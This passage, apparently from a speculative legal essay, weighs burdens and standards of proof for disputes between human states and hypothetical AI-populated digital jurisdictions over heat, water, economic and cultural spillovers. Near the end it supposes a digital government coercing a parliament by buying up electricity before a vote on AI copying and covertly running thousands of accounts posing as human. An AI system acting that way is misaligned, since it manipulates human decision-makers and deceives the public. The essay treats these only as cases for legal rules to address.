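The threshold depends on what the claimant asks for. Suppose the digital jurisdiction's discharge has a 40 percent chance of destroying $1 billion worth of fisheries and crops, and switching to air cooling would prevent the loss for $100 million. If the discharge is harmless, requiring the switch wastes $100 million, so C is $100 million. If it is harmful, allowing it loses $1 billion but saves the $100 million, so H is $900 million. The switch is therefore worth requiring at any probability above 10 percent. Shutting the computers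 down for the three hottest weeks of the year might also prevent the loss, but it would cost $750 million. C is then $750 million, H is $250 million, and the threshold is 75 percent. With a 40 percent chance of harm, a tribunal should order air cooling and refuse the shutdown.

This also helps to explain the tuna order. A small cut in fishing until the full hearing would have hurt Japan far less than a permanent ban, so it was reasonable to require less certainty. A digital jurisdiction should likewise expect a tribunal to order a two-month limit on its discharge more readily than a permanent one.

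The formula also shows how much reversing the burden would matter. Under a standard of "more likely than not", reversal changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under a standard of 75 percent, it changes the result whenever the probability of harm is between 25 and 75 percent. A neighbour that must prove harm loses unless that probability is at least 75 percent, whereas a digital jurisdiction that must prove safety loses unless it is 25 percent or less. In the 40 percent case, the digital jurisdiction wins under the first rule and its neighbour wins under the second.

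The threshold is only as reliable as the values of C, the burden of the restriction, and H, the harm it would prevent. Suppose a tribunal is considering a one-week pause for minds that run a thousand times faster than humans. If it measures the lost week by the clock and finds that C is a tenth of H, the threshold is 10 percent. If it counts the thousand weeks those minds would have experienced, C is a hundred times H, and even certain harm would not justify the pause. More measurements of the river could not settle which way of counting is right.

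Very large values of H cause the opposite problem. If H is the extinction of humanity and a tribunal values it at a million times C, a one-in-a-million danger is enough to justify a restriction. For all anyone knows, almost any project could be that dangerous, and so could some delays. The result is more useful for comparing precautions. It supports measures that impose little burden, such as an extra emergency shut-off, even at very small probabilities, but it supports banning a whole society only at much higher ones.

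### Between the two burdens

A treaty could impose a duty to disclose, which is the simplest middle course between making the downstream country prove everything and making the digital jurisdiction prove that it is safe. The digital government could publish how much heat it releases each hour and keep the underlying records for several years. If it objects that full records would reveal its chip designs or its inhabitants' private lives, an expert whom both sides trust could inspect the sensitive parts and report only what is relevant to the river. A digital government could also overwhelm a human court with a trillion readings, so the duty should include a summary that human engineers can check.

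A duty to disclose needs a penalty, such as an adverse inference, in which the tribunal assumes that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. International courts are cautious about drawing such inferences. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against it from the refusal. A treaty could remove the doubt by stating that if the cooling logs go missing, the tribunal will accept the neighbour's estimate of the discharge unless other evidence contradicts it.

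A rebuttable presumption goes further by treating a fact as established until the other side disproves it. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, is a recent model. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But once the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

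Tran sees the directive as recognising that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in obtaining evidence. The directive's rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have no experience with them yet. They protect only individuals, so neither a government nor a fishing company could use them. Even so, the combination of disclosure and presumption would suit a river treaty well, because the neighbour would have to bring some evidence before the digital side had to answer.

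Joint monitoring prevents many disputes about evidence. The recorders at Trail gave both governments the same readings, and New Jersey's agreement let federal officials test sewage at its source. On the river, the two sides could jointly own gauges at the cooling outlet and at the border, sealed so that neither side could alter them alone. The gauges would also protect the digital side if an upstream human power station had heated the water, because they would show that the river was already warm when it arrived, but they would not show why the fish died.

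A bond secures money for compensation before anyone knows whether harm will occur. Suppose the digital jurisdiction deposits $1 billion in human territory and gets it back after ten years if no serious harm occurs. If it could have earned 5 percent a year on the money, the bond costs it $50 million a year, less than half a percent of its electricity bill at $150 a megawatt-hour. Somebody must still decide whether harm has occurred. If the deposit is returned automatically unless the neighbour proves harm, the neighbour still bears the burden of proof. Holding the deposit until the digital jurisdiction proves that it did no harm shifts the burden to that jurisdiction. Bonds suit losses that money can repair, but they are a poor substitute for caution where the loss would be permanent.

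### A burden for each spillover

No single burden would suit all four spillovers. A treaty could divide the work of proof as follows:

| Spillover | Who should prove what | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | The builder proves in advance that the river will stay within its limit. Later, the neighbour proves its loss, and a breach of the limit creates a presumption about the cause. | More likely than not |
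| Resource use | Each side proves what it takes and what it needs. | More likely than not |
| Economic pressure | The human government proves the loss and its cause. | More likely than not for payments and temporary measures, higher for lasting bans |
| Culture | The government that wants to restrict speech proves serious harm. | Clear and convincing |

The case for shifting part of the burden of proof is strongest for heat. The digital jurisdiction knows its power use, the physics is simple, and a cautious design costs much less than losing a fishery. The jurisdiction should therefore have to show before construction that the river will stay below, say, 28°C at the border. If the gauges later record a breach of that limit and fish die at the same time, the tribunal should presume that the heat killed them. The jurisdiction could rebut this by showing that disease had broken out or that someone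 upstream had caused the breach. The fishery should still have to prove how many fish it lost, because it keeps the catch records.

The presumption should apply only to heat in the river. Warmth that a data center adds to the air is much harder to distinguish from ordinary weather, so a town a few kilometres away should have to prove that the heat reached it. The town could ask for the jurisdiction's records to help prove this. The same rules should bind a human power station whose warm water reaches a digital city.

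When jurisdictions share water, each knows more about its own use than the other does. The digital jurisdiction can meter what its cooling towers evaporate, and the downstream government knows how much its farms and households require. Estimates of future needs should also come from whoever relies on them, as Pakistan learned in the Kishenganga case when it submitted none for its farmers. If a digital government wanted a larger share because its population had grown, it should have to prove the increase and how much water the new minds need. Nobody else could count those minds, and the government would have an obvious motive to exaggerate.

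For economic losses, the claimant should carry the ordinary burden of proof, because many things can lower wages and humans hold most of the records of jobs and pay. Trade law already expects an importing country to prove injury and separate it from other causes. Presuming that digital competition caused every factory closure would hold digital minds liable for losses caused by bad management and changing fashions. It would also encourage failing companies to blame digital minds. The standard of proof should depend on the remedy. A human government could give displaced workers temporary support on fairly weak evidence, because it could stop the payments if later studies found another cause. A permanent ban on digital labour would harm consumers and digital workers far more, so it should need much stronger proof.

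Coercion is an exception, since the evidence of a digital government's motives would be in its own files. If it bought up electricity just before a human parliament voted on AI copying and stopped as soon as the bill failed, a tribunal should be willing to infer a motive, as the International Court of Justice inferred Albania's knowledge of the mines. The timing alone would prove little if the purchases also matched a seasonal rise in demand.

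Claims of harm from cultural influence should meet the strictest standard of proof, because a mistaken restriction silences speakers and deprives listeners, while the supposed harm is often a matter of taste. To ban digital films, a human government should have to identify a serious harm and support the claim with clear and convincing evidence. It should not be able to ban them just because nobody has proved them harmless.

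A court should need less proof to make a speaker disclose its identity than to ban its speech, since an honest speaker loses little by disclosing it. If investigators traced thousands of supposedly human accounts to computers that the digital government controlled, that government should have to explain who was running them. If it refused, the court could presume that the accounts were the government's own and order it to label them. The court should still require clear and convincing evidence of harm before banning what the accounts said.
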